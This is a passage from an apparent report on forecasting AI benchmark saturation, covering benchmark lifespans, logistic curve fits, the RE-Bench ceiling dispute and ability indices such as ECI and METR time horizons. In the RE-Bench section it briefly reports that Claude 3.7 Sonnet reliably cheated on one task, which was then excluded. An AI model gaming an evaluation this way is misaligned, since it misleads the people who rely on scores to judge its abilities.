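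The last group shows that SWE-bench Verified's jump after a four-month plateau was not unusual. But 22% isn't the chance that a current plateau will end in a jump, because the program sorted the histories after the jumps had happened. Some of the histories in the middle group may also have jumped after the data ended.

The 35% figure is not a saturation rate either, because the researchers rescaled each history to run from its own lowest score to its highest. A benchmark stuck at 60% can therefore have the same shape as one stuck at 99%. They note that a history can flatten because technical progress stalls, researchers lose interest, or scores reach the ceiling.

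Ott and colleagues also labelled a benchmark "disbanded" in a given year if it had no results from that year onward. The number of disbanded benchmarks was highest in 2021, which they attribute partly to the data ending in mid-2022. This is censoring again, since a benchmark with no results in the last few months of the data may still get new ones later. They did not estimate lifespans, and anyone using their data to do so would first need to correct for the censoring.

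The study's most useful lesson for forecasters is probably that many benchmarks are neglected. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. If coding benchmarks are similar, many new ones will fall out of use without ever saturating. A median life of 15 months therefore applies only to benchmarks that laboratories adopt, and the way those benchmarks enter the record introduces other biases.

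### Are lifespans shrinking?

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* claims that the life cycle of benchmarks has shrunk from years to months, but gives no lifespan data. The host of Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* similarly has the impression that most benchmarks now last months and very good ones last a year or two. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) tried to measure longevity, but had usable score changes for only a handful of benchmarks, a sample it calls far too small for conclusions.

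In the worked example, the four benchmarks that reached 80% took 32, 15, 8 and 4 months, in order of release. Part of this decline comes from counting only benchmarks that have already reached 80%, because recent ones can be included only if they got there quickly. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, was only 11 months old in October 2026, so if it had needed 20 months, it would not have been included.

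It is fairer to compare benchmarks over the same length of time. For five of the eight, we know whether they reached 80% within eight months. The three released before 2025 did not, and the two released in 2025 did. If release date made no difference, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two that reached 80% were also the two newest. This result suggests, but is far from proving, that newer benchmarks saturate faster.

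The opening scores give some support to the idea that benchmarks are saturating faster. HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro all started between 23% and 33%, but each of the later two took about half as long to reach 80% as the one before it. Higher opening scores can't explain the shorter times, except perhaps for SWE-Bench Pro, where a weak scaffold may have made the opening score too low.

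Lifespans could also shrink because people find faults sooner. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after 18 months but retracted its February 2026 recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in less than five months, on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI says AI models now make it practical to inspect tasks at a scale that used to be too expensive. Cheaper audits could keep shortening the time to retirement even if models stopped improving.

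Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, offers GPQA as a counterexample. By his account, this set of graduate-level science questions, released in late 2023, stayed useful for about two years, through the arrival of models trained to reason at length. It was expensive to build because experts tested one another's questions. By contrast, models mastered many of the early tasks in MirrorCode, which asks them to recreate an existing program without seeing its code, before the benchmark was released. Builders can still make durable benchmarks, but they also misjudge how hard their tasks will be for the next models.

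Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, tracks the spread of the ten best scores on each benchmark, using only models released in the previous 12 months. By this measure, HumanEval and a similar test, MBPP, stopped separating models early on, while SWE-bench Verified still separated them in 2026. The measure can lag, however, because the top ten may include models almost a year old, whose lower scores keep the spread wide even if the newest models have tied.

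### Giving recent benchmarks more weight

If lifespans may be shrinking, recent benchmarks should get more weight. Hudson's 12-month window is one way to do this, but a strict cutoff works badly with so few cases. If we keep only the benchmarks released in the two years before October 2026, S drops to zero at eight months, because SWE-Bench Pro is the last one under observation and it reached 80% then. A single case would thus lead us to estimate that no benchmark lasts longer than eight months.

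Gradual weights avoid this. Suppose a benchmark's weight halves for every year since its release. SWE-Bench Pro then has a weight of 0.47 and HumanEval one of 0.03. We replace the counts d and n in the Kaplan-Meier formula with sums of weights:

S(4) = 1 − 0.53/2.54 = 0.79

S(8) = 0.79 × (1 − 0.47/0.85) = 0.35

The median life falls from 15 months to 8, and the chance of lasting more than a year falls from 64% to 35%. The one-year halving time is a guess, and eight benchmarks are too few to estimate a better one. A reasonable forecast would give both results and treat 8 to 15 months as the range for the median. Individual benchmarks vary much more than that.

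### When a benchmark has only one or two scores

The lifespans of earlier benchmarks are most useful when a benchmark is new and has too few scores to fit a curve reliably. Even with a known ceiling, fitting an S-curve requires estimating its position in time and its steepness, which takes at least two scores. With only two, the curve passes exactly through both, so the fit can't show whether either score was unusual.

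In November 2025, a forecast for SWE-Bench Pro could use two scores, 23.3% from September and 51.6% from November. An S-curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% would have reached 80% around the end of January 2026. The reference class at that time contained HumanEval, SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 1.0. Their median life was 15 months, which pointed to December 2026. The record passed 80% in June 2026, so the forecast from the curve was about four months too early and the forecast from lifespans was about six months too late.

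Neither method was clearly more accurate, but the curve was much more sensitive to the opening score. If a better scaffold had raised that score by 25 points, the curve's forecast would have moved from January 2026 to about August 2027. The forecast from lifespans would not have changed, because it doesn't use the benchmark's scores.

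## Fitting a curve to the benchmark's own scores

Once a benchmark has several dated scores, a forecaster can extend its own history instead of relying on how long other benchmarks lasted. Frontier scores tend to trace an S-curve, and the standard formula for one is the logistic curve:

p(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p(t) is the frontier score at time t, C is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and t₀ is the date when the score is half of C. The forecaster normally chooses C in advance and estimates k and t₀ from the scores, and the choice of C often affects the forecast more than the fitting does.

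### From scores to a date

A straight line is easier to extend than a curve, so the forecaster first straightens the history. Dividing each score by the ceiling gives q, the share of the reachable range that the best model has covered. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds of q gives its logit:

logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)) = k(t − t₀)

The logit is 0 when the score is half the ceiling, −2.2 at 10% of the ceiling and 2.2 at 90%. If the frontier follows a logistic curve, its logits rise by a constant k each month. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logits and finds the date when the line reaches the logit of the target score.

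On SWE-Bench Pro, the record rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months to June 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the logits of these scores are −1.19 and 1.41. The logit rose by 2.60, or 0.32 a month, which means the odds of solving a task grew by 38% a month. The logit of 90% is 2.20, which is 0.79 above the June value. At the same rate, the record would reach 90% in about two and a half months, by late August.

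By September the line had reached about 91%, but Claude Fable 5.1 set a record of only 81.2% that month. The most likely reason is that faulty tasks limited scores on the original version of the benchmark. Later repairs suggested that this ceiling was between 82% and 85%. A curve fitted to the same two scores with a ceiling of 85% gives about 84% for September, but this is hindsight, because the 85% estimate depends on the September score.

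A forecaster looking for a published ceiling in July 2026 would have found OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which implies a ceiling of 70%. The curve can't be fitted with that ceiling, because the model's score of 80.3% gives q = 80.3/70 = 1.15, or 115% of the solvable tasks. The odds, q/(1 − q), are then negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

Setting the ceiling just above the record score makes the calculation possible but sensitive to small changes in the score. With a ceiling of 81%, one more solved task out of 731 would raise the latest logit by 0.22, compared with less than 0.01 with a ceiling of 100%.

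### How the choice of dates changes the slope

OpenAI reported that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the logits of these scores are 1.09 and 1.44, so a straight line through them rises about 0.06 a month. The logit of 90% is 0.75 above the second score's, so the line reaches it about 13 months later, in March 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, eleven months before the forecast date for 90%.

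Part of the error comes from the dates. If we date the scores by model release, the same rise took only about 3.6 months, so the slope is 0.10 a month and the line reaches 90% in mid-July 2026. With the same scores and ceiling, this forecast is eight months earlier but still three months too late.

There is a case for either window. By February, three months had passed without a new record, and a line fitted only through November leaves them out. But a frontier score stays flat between records and then jumps, so progress looks slow in a window that ends just before a jump and fast in one that ends just after. A window from August 2025 to the jump in April 2026 gives a slope of 0.21 a month, more than three times the figure from OpenAI's window. Each window contains so few releases that one model can determine the result.

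### Fitting the whole history

A longer history reduces this problem. The table uses the five SWE-bench Verified scores from August 2024 to November 2025 in the record above, with dates rounded to whole months and a ceiling of 100%.

| Months since release | Frontier score | Logit | Score on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% | −0.70 | 38.6% |
| 2 | 49.0% | −0.04 | 45.0% |
| 6 | 62.3% | 0.50 | 58.1% |
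| 12 | 74.9% | 1.09 | 75.4% |
| 15 | 80.9% | 1.44 | 82.0% |

The best line by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared gaps between the logits and the line as small as possible, is:

logit = −0.462 + 0.132 × months

The line reaches 2.20, the logit of 90%, after 20.2 months, in mid-to-late April 2026. Mythos Preview passed 90% on 7 April. The close match involves a good deal of luck, because the record passed 90% in a single jump that the line did not predict. Still, a forecaster who used the whole history in late 2025 would have done far better than one who used only the latest few months.

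The forecaster can estimate the uncertainty in this date with a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on artificial histories. The forecaster records the five residuals, which are the gaps between the logits and the fitted line. To create each history, the forecaster adds a randomly chosen residual to the line's value at each score's date, allowing repeats. Fitting a new line to each history gives a new forecast date for 90%. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these forecast dates forms the interval, here roughly February to July 2026.

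This interval is too narrow because the fitting method places the line as close as possible to these five points, so the residuals understate the typical error. A standard formula that corrects for small samples gives an interval from December 2025 to December 2026. Even this interval assumes a ceiling of 100% and a straight line.

### Why early scores barely constrain the date

While scores are far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is almost the same as exponential growth:

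p(t) ≈ C × e^(k(t − t₀))

Doubling C and moving t₀ later by ln(2)/k months leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Early scores can therefore show how fast the frontier is growing, but not whether the ceiling is high and far off or low and close.

Two invented curves illustrate the problem. Both start at 2% and match again after six months.

| Month | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
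| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 12 | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| 18 | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| 30 | 89.2% | 38.8% |

After a year, the two curves differ by only 2.3 points, while a score near 17% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.7 points. The difference becomes obvious at 18 months, when one curve is at its steepest and the other is flattening. Before then, which curve fits the scores better would be almost random, even though one reaches 90% after about 30 months and the other never does.

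In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) predicted scores on older language benchmarks from the compute used to train each model. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Combining many tasks averages out some of the errors on individual ones. A coding benchmark's score also combines hundreds of tasks, but they resemble one another more, so the errors may average out less.

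An error of 6 points would matter a lot near the top of SWE-bench Verified, because the five-score line takes about four months to rise from 84% to 90%. Owen also knew how much computation had gone into each model, whereas a forecast by date has to make the further assumption that laboratories will keep improving their models at the same pace. Forecasting general ability first and then converting it into a score makes that assumption explicit.

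### The dispute over RE-Bench

The ceiling is especially hard to choose when a benchmark's scores have no fixed maximum. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as fine-tuning a small language model or speeding up code for a graphics chip. Each task starts with working code, which scores 0, and a strong human reference solution scores 1. An agent that beats the reference solution scores above 1. In Optimise LLM Foundry, for example, the agent would have to cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to below 94, the time the reference solution takes.

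METR also had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks. *RE-Bench* (2025) reports that 82% of the attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solutions.

AI 2027, a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research within a few years, made RE-Bench the subject of a public argument. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods estimates when RE-Bench will be saturated, then adds time for the remaining differences between the benchmark's tasks and real research.

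The forecast used five of the benchmark's seven tasks. It excluded one because models could do well on it by luck given several attempts, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6, close to the human median of 0.66 for eight hours of work. The forecast set saturation at 1.5, a score estimated to beat about 95% of human attempts.

They then fitted a logistic curve with a lower limit of 0. Because the ceiling was unknown, they drew it at random from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The logistic curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved this date by around half a year, which they considered a small effect.

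The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, extracted the data and let a fitting program choose the ceiling as well. The program put the ceiling close to the scores models had already reached, as if RE-Bench were almost saturated. Titotal did not believe this result either, but used it to show that the scores could not determine the ceiling, so the forecast depended on the forecasters' guess. The forecasters' test of that guess was also too narrow, because they only tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all well above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target.

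Titotal also noticed that the simulation used the forecasters' own ranges instead of the fitted date. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

The AI 2027 team replied that a fit with a ceiling of about 0.5 should get no weight, because human reference solutions already scored 1. They had based their own ceiling on METR's estimates of the highest achievable score on each task and on the best human scores, and they defended using judgement to adjust a statistical fit. They agreed that the text had been unclear about the adjustment, and Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that the date was insensitive to the ceiling only within the range they had tried. The team later dropped RE-Bench from its forecasting model.

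Both sides had a point. A forecaster who knows that people have scored 1 should not accept a fitted ceiling of 0.5. But knowing that the ceiling is above 1 does not show that it is above 1.5, and the forecasters assigned only about a 2% chance to a ceiling below 1.5. Their average of 2.0 was also fairly high, since by their own account the midpoints of METR's estimated ceilings averaged 1.67.

We can use later scores to check how much this mattered. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025. The dates below come from a straight line through those two scores.

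| Assumed ceiling | Date when the line reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | September 2026 |
| 2.00 | October 2026 |
| 1.75 | December 2026 |
| 1.55 | September 2027 |
| 1.50 or lower | Never |

The forecast date moves by only about three months across the range of ceilings that Lifland and Jurkovic tried, but just below that range it moves by most of a year, and then the fit gives no date at all. This supports titotal's objection to the sensitivity test, although a forecast of 2026 was still reasonable for anyone with good reason to assume a ceiling of 1.75 or more. The dates are rough because the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, and the earlier score may not cover the same five.

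In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reported a score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On Optimise LLM Foundry, the newer model cut the running time to 47 seconds, half the human reference solution's time. A ceiling near 0.5 was therefore badly wrong, and the hypothetical ceiling of 1.4 now looks doubtful too. There seems to be no later published score on this scale, so it is unclear whether any model has reached 1.5.

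Epoch AI's account also gives Gemini 3 Pro a score, 1.13, so the model has two scores. A forecaster who combined that 1.13 with Google DeepMind's 1.27 would get a gain of 0.14, while Google DeepMind's own two scores give a gain of 0.23. Mixing the sources would make the slope more than a third lower.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses another scale, converting METR's runs into passes and failures. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.97 and Claude Opus 4.5 averages 0.62. The maximum is 1, so the benchmark is nearly saturated on this measure. But a pass only means that a run cleared some threshold, so these averages can't be used to extend the history of normalised scores.

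Results on a similar benchmark suggest that the best models of late 2026 would score well above 1 on RE-Bench. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a starting solution to each of 100 research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. We can't tell from these results whether RE-Bench scores have reached 1.5, because the problems come from many scientific fields and the percentages don't show how large the wins were.

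Forecasters' judgement was not reliably better than the fitted curve. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey that asked people to predict AI progress during 2025. RE-Bench was the worst question, relative to other forecasters, for two members of the AI 2027 team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, because they expected faster progress. The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, close to the actual 1.13.

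### Checks before relying on a fit

The RE-Bench dispute suggests a simple rule for the first check, which is to vary the ceiling over every plausible value, including values below the target. Here is the five-score fit for SWE-bench Verified with different ceilings:

| Assumed ceiling | Slope per month | Date when the line reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.132 | April 2026 |
| 96% | 0.143 | June 2026 |
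| 92% | 0.158 | October 2026 |
| 90% or lower | Varies | Never |

Assuming a lower ceiling makes the fitted line steeper but moves the target's logit much further away, so the forecast date moves later. OpenAI's February 2026 audit implied a ceiling of about 84%. Taken literally, that ceiling rules out a score of 90%, but a model reached 90% about six weeks later.

Including uncertainty about the ceiling in the interval is better than picking one row of the table. In each round of the bootstrap, the forecaster can draw a new ceiling from a range of plausible values and refit the line. Some rounds will produce no date. If that happens in a fifth of all rounds, the forecast should include a 20% chance that published scores never reach the target. Leaving those rounds out would make the benchmark's end look nearer and more certain than it is.

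The next check is to refit the line without the most recent score. Dropping the 80.9% from November 2025 moves the date when the Verified line reaches 90% from April 2026 to March, so the forecast does not depend heavily on that score. Dropping the first score instead moves the date to June 2026. The first score on any benchmark is especially suspect because the early scaffold may have been weak. SWE-Bench Pro has only two scores, so dropping either one leaves too few to fit a line.

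The most demanding check is to hide the later scores and see whether the method would have predicted them. The table repeats the Verified fit after each new score, using only the scores available at that point and a ceiling of 100%.

| Last score used | Forecast date for 90% | Prediction for the next score | Actual next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | May 2025 | 78% | 62.3% (February 2025) |
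| February 2025 | Late October 2025 | 85% | 74.9% (August 2025) |
| August 2025 | March 2026 | 83% | 80.9% (November 2025) |
| November 2025 | April 2026 | 90% | 93.9% (April 2026) |

The first two forecasts were far too optimistic because they extended the rapid gains of the benchmark's first two months in a straight line. The AI 2027 scenario was also too optimistic. In April 2025, it predicted a score of 85% on the same benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5% (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

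After three predictions in a row that were too high, a forecaster in November 2025 had good reason to expect 90% later than the fitted date of April 2026. That adjustment would have made the forecast worse, because Mythos Preview then scored four points above the curve. But three errors in the same direction are still evidence that the curve has the wrong shape or ceiling, and they justify a wider interval on the later side.

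All of these checks require scores from a single series. In mid-2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 83% in Epoch AI's own evaluations and 95.5% among those reported by developers. A forecaster who switched from developers' scores to Epoch AI's after April 2026 would see the record fall by more than ten points.

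## Forecasting general ability first, then the benchmark score

The slope of a curve fitted to one benchmark's scores mixes two quantities: how fast models are improving in general, and how strongly that benchmark responds when they do. If general ability rises by g points a month, and each point adds α to the logit of the score, the fitted line rises each month by

k = α × g

A forecaster who fits the curve directly has to estimate k from a handful of record scores. Estimating α and g separately lets the forecaster use much more data. Results on dozens of other benchmarks, including retired ones, show how fast ability is rising, and scores from models that never held a record show how a benchmark's score depends on ability.

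The forecaster first extends the trend in general ability to a future date, then converts the result into a benchmark score. This helps only if the measure of ability keeps working after individual benchmarks saturate. Researchers have tried measuring ability with ratings based on human votes, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the length of the tasks that models can complete.

### Ratings from human votes

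Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting frontier models' benchmark scores. Each method started from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. Two methods predicted the benchmark score directly from that input. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict the score.

One such measure was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. As in chess, a model gains points by winning. The other measure was the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

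To test the methods, the researchers took 38 models with scores on six language benchmarks and divided them into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second group's scores, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Measure of ability | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
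|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

For forecasts based on release date, forecasting Elo first cut the error by about a quarter, and forecasting the principal component first cut it by about a third. But forecasting Elo first made the forecasts based on training compute much worse, so the extra step doesn't always help. These results are fairly weak evidence about forecasting a coding benchmark a year ahead, because each test group had few frontier models, some test periods lasted only two months, and none of the six benchmarks was agentic.

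For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings, because almost every frontier model had an Elo rating while many lacked some of the benchmark scores. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of the record-setting models over time. They then fitted an S-curve that predicts benchmark score from rating, using all the models they had, including weak ones.

The researchers made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. One covered models in their own simple scaffold, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks. The other included the best public results, such as 62.2% for the same model. The forecast date for a 90% score was March 2026 with the best public scaffolds and January 2028, almost two years later, with the simple one. Published scores can only be used to test the March 2026 forecast.

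| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) | April 2026 |
| RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| RE-Bench reaches 1 | December 2026 (95% interval August 2025 to May 2033) | By November 2025 |

The two-step method's forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was only weeks off. A straight line fitted directly to the record scores up to February 2025 had given late October 2025, more than five months too early. This favours the two-step method, but it is only one result. Luck also played a part, because the forecast score for January was six points too high before Claude Mythos Preview raised the record by 13 points in one jump.

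The forecast for RE-Bench was about a year too late. The researchers had scores for only eight models, and they warned that METR had not put much effort into getting the best performance from those models. They also warned that models trained to reason at length might improve faster than the data suggested.

The January forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench relied on the same trend in Elo ratings, so an error in that trend would have pushed both in the same direction. But the forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for RE-Bench. At least one of the conversions from rating to score must therefore have been wrong, perhaps because the scaffolds changed.

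An Elo rating describes a model only in relation to the other models on the site, so a rating of 1,400 can mean something different a year later, after new models have joined. Voters also judge answers in a conversation, which is quite different from checking whether a patch works.

### An index built from many benchmarks

The statistical model in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* needs no votes, only published scores. Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

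score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α is large when the tasks are about equally hard.

The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but that is enough because the models that two benchmarks have in common tie both to the same scale. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every C and D and halving every α gives the same predictions. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

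On this scale, the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The trend was nearly linear, even though the formula contains no dates.

The time a benchmark takes to go from 50% to 90% follows directly. The logit rises by 2.2 over that range, so ability has to rise by 2.2/α. At 0.55 units a year, this takes

2.2/(0.55 × α) years

A steeper benchmark therefore saturates sooner after it reaches 50%. Epoch AI gives two example slopes on the website of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same formula with a different scale. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. They score 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

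ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, or about 5 per original unit, so going from 50% to 90% should take 2.2/(0.55 × 5) = 0.8 years. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same estimated difficulty but a slope of only 0.08 per ECI point, or 1.9 per original unit, so the same rise should take 2.1 years.

The growth rate has held up well so far. The original 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points, and in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At this rate, the two waits become nine months and two years. The trend line gives an ECI of 165.8 for mid-September 2026, when Epoch AI put the newest leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 166. Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year, so a forecaster should not assume that the rate will stay at 14.

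Even if the rate stays steady, the ability forecast adds several months of uncertainty. For 1 January 2027, the trend line gives an ECI of 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. At 14 points a year, that interval runs from about three months behind the trend to more than five months ahead of it.

### How much time a harder benchmark buys

In this formula, raising a benchmark's difficulty by one ECI point delays every score on it by 1/14 of a year, or 26 days, so raising it by ten points delays them by about eight and a half months. Only making the tasks harder postpones saturation, but the climb from 50% to 90% takes just as long because its length depends on the slope. Every model may still score close to zero for much of the extra time.

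The difference in difficulty between two benchmarks can be estimated from models tested on both. If the newer benchmark divides a model's odds of success by r, and both have the same slope α, the newer one is harder by ln(r)/α ECI points. Models' odds were roughly 4 times lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and ln(4) is 1.39. A reasonable estimate of the slope for Verified is 0.09 per ECI point (worked out below), which makes Pro about 15 points harder. That difference should have delayed saturation by 13 months.

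In practice the delay was shorter, especially at high scores. The record on SWE-bench Verified passed 50% between October 2024 and February 2025, and the record on SWE-bench Pro did so in November 2025, 9 to 13 months later. At 80%, the delay was only seven months. If the delay really shrinks as scores rise, Pro has the steeper slope, and assuming equal slopes overestimated the delay at high scores. The weak scaffold used for Pro's first scores may also explain part of the difference.

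### The poor fit on SWE-bench Verified

A single ability score can't describe everything a model is good at, and this is a bigger problem for coding than for most subjects. The formula predicted scores on most well-covered benchmarks fairly accurately, but Epoch AI singles out SWE-bench Verified as an exception. Its predictions there were too high for models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch AI sees as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code.

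The published ECI values show how much this matters for a forecast. A logit line fitted to the five record scores from August 2024 to November 2025, against the ECI of the models that set them, has a slope of 0.09 per ECI point and reaches 50% at an ECI of 136. The table applies this line to eight models not used in the fit.

| Model | ECI | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | 68% | 74.5% |
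| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 73% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 82% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 84% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 85% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 86% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 92% | 95.0% |

The errors are never much more than six points, which is respectable for models released up to seven months after the last score in the fit. But when scores are this high, models take a long time to gain six points. Gemini 3 Pro got the score expected of a model whose general ability was almost four months behind its own. It is 8.6 ECI points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, or about seven months of progress, but scored only 1.7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

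The line reaches 90% at an ECI of about 160. In November 2025 the leader was Gemini 3 Pro at 153, so at 14 points a year a forecaster would have expected a 90% score in late May 2026. That date falls between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the public release of Fable 5 in June. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it uses ECI values from September 2026. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so a forecaster in 2025 would have had slightly different values.

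A narrower index should fit coding benchmarks better. Epoch AI now publishes one for software engineering, the SWE-ECI, which changes the order of the leaders. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the SWE-ECI. At the general index's growth rate, three points equal two and a half months of progress. However, a narrow index rests on fewer benchmarks, so the one being forecast may have a large influence on it.

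Epoch AI thinks the formula probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks while nearly all models score close to zero, which would make forecasts of their saturation too late. It seems sensible to wait until several models score above 10% before relying on a fitted D.

Epoch AI's researchers are cautious about using the index to forecast a single benchmark. They think it is most promising for benchmarks with few results of their own. For benchmarks that depend on a specialised skill, they suggest that extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores may work better.

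### Task length as a measure of ability

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people, and a forecaster can describe a benchmark's difficulty the same way. Because both use the same unit, the forecaster can make a first forecast before any model has attempted the benchmark.

To measure time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the time people took. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

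To turn a time horizon into a benchmark score, suppose that the logarithms of the benchmark's task lengths follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose also that the model's chance of success falls with log task length along a cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same shape as a logistic one. The expected score is then

score = Φ((log₂ h − log₂ m)/S), with S = √(w² + s²)

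Here h is the model's time horizon, m is the median task length, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. w is the spread of the task lengths, and s describes how gradually the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Both w and s are standard deviations, measured in doublings of task length.

A model scores 50% when its time horizon equals the median task length. The cumulative normal curve reaches 90% at 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so a score of 90% takes another 1.28 × S doublings, where S is the combined spread in doublings. If w is 1.5 and s is 2, S is 2.5, and going from 50% to 90% takes 3.2 doublings, or about 13 months at four months per doubling.

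The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which updated the tasks and the estimates, estimates it at 130.8 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole record. The 3.2 doublings take almost 14 months at the recent rate and 21 months at the long-run rate. Most forecasters would prefer the recent rate because it describes the models that are now improving.

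SWE-bench Verified has enough data to try this. Brand and Denain report estimates that 39% of its tasks would take an engineer under 15 minutes and 91% under an hour. On a normal curve, these shares lie 0.28 standard deviations below the median and 1.34 above it. The two time limits are two doublings apart, so w = 2/1.62 = 1.2 doublings, and the median task takes about 19 minutes. This curve predicts that about one of the 500 tasks would take more than four hours. The actual number is three, so the bell curve is a fair approximation.

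METR's own tasks give an estimate of s. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% time horizon, a difference of 2 to 2.6 doublings. The 50% and 80% points of a normal curve are 0.84 standard deviations apart, so s is between 2.4 and 3.1 doublings. The combined spread is then 2.7 to 3.3 doublings. Going from 50% to 90% should take 3.4 to 4.2 doublings, or 15 to 18 months at the recent rate. The record rose from 49.0% in October 2024 to 93.9% in April 2026, in just under 18 months.

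A doubling time measured on SWE-bench Verified itself would have produced a much worse forecast. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. At that pace, the record would have reached 90% between June and August 2025. They suggest that the benchmark's time estimates may be too short, particularly for its easier tasks, which would make early progress look faster than it was.

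### Whose time, and which doublings

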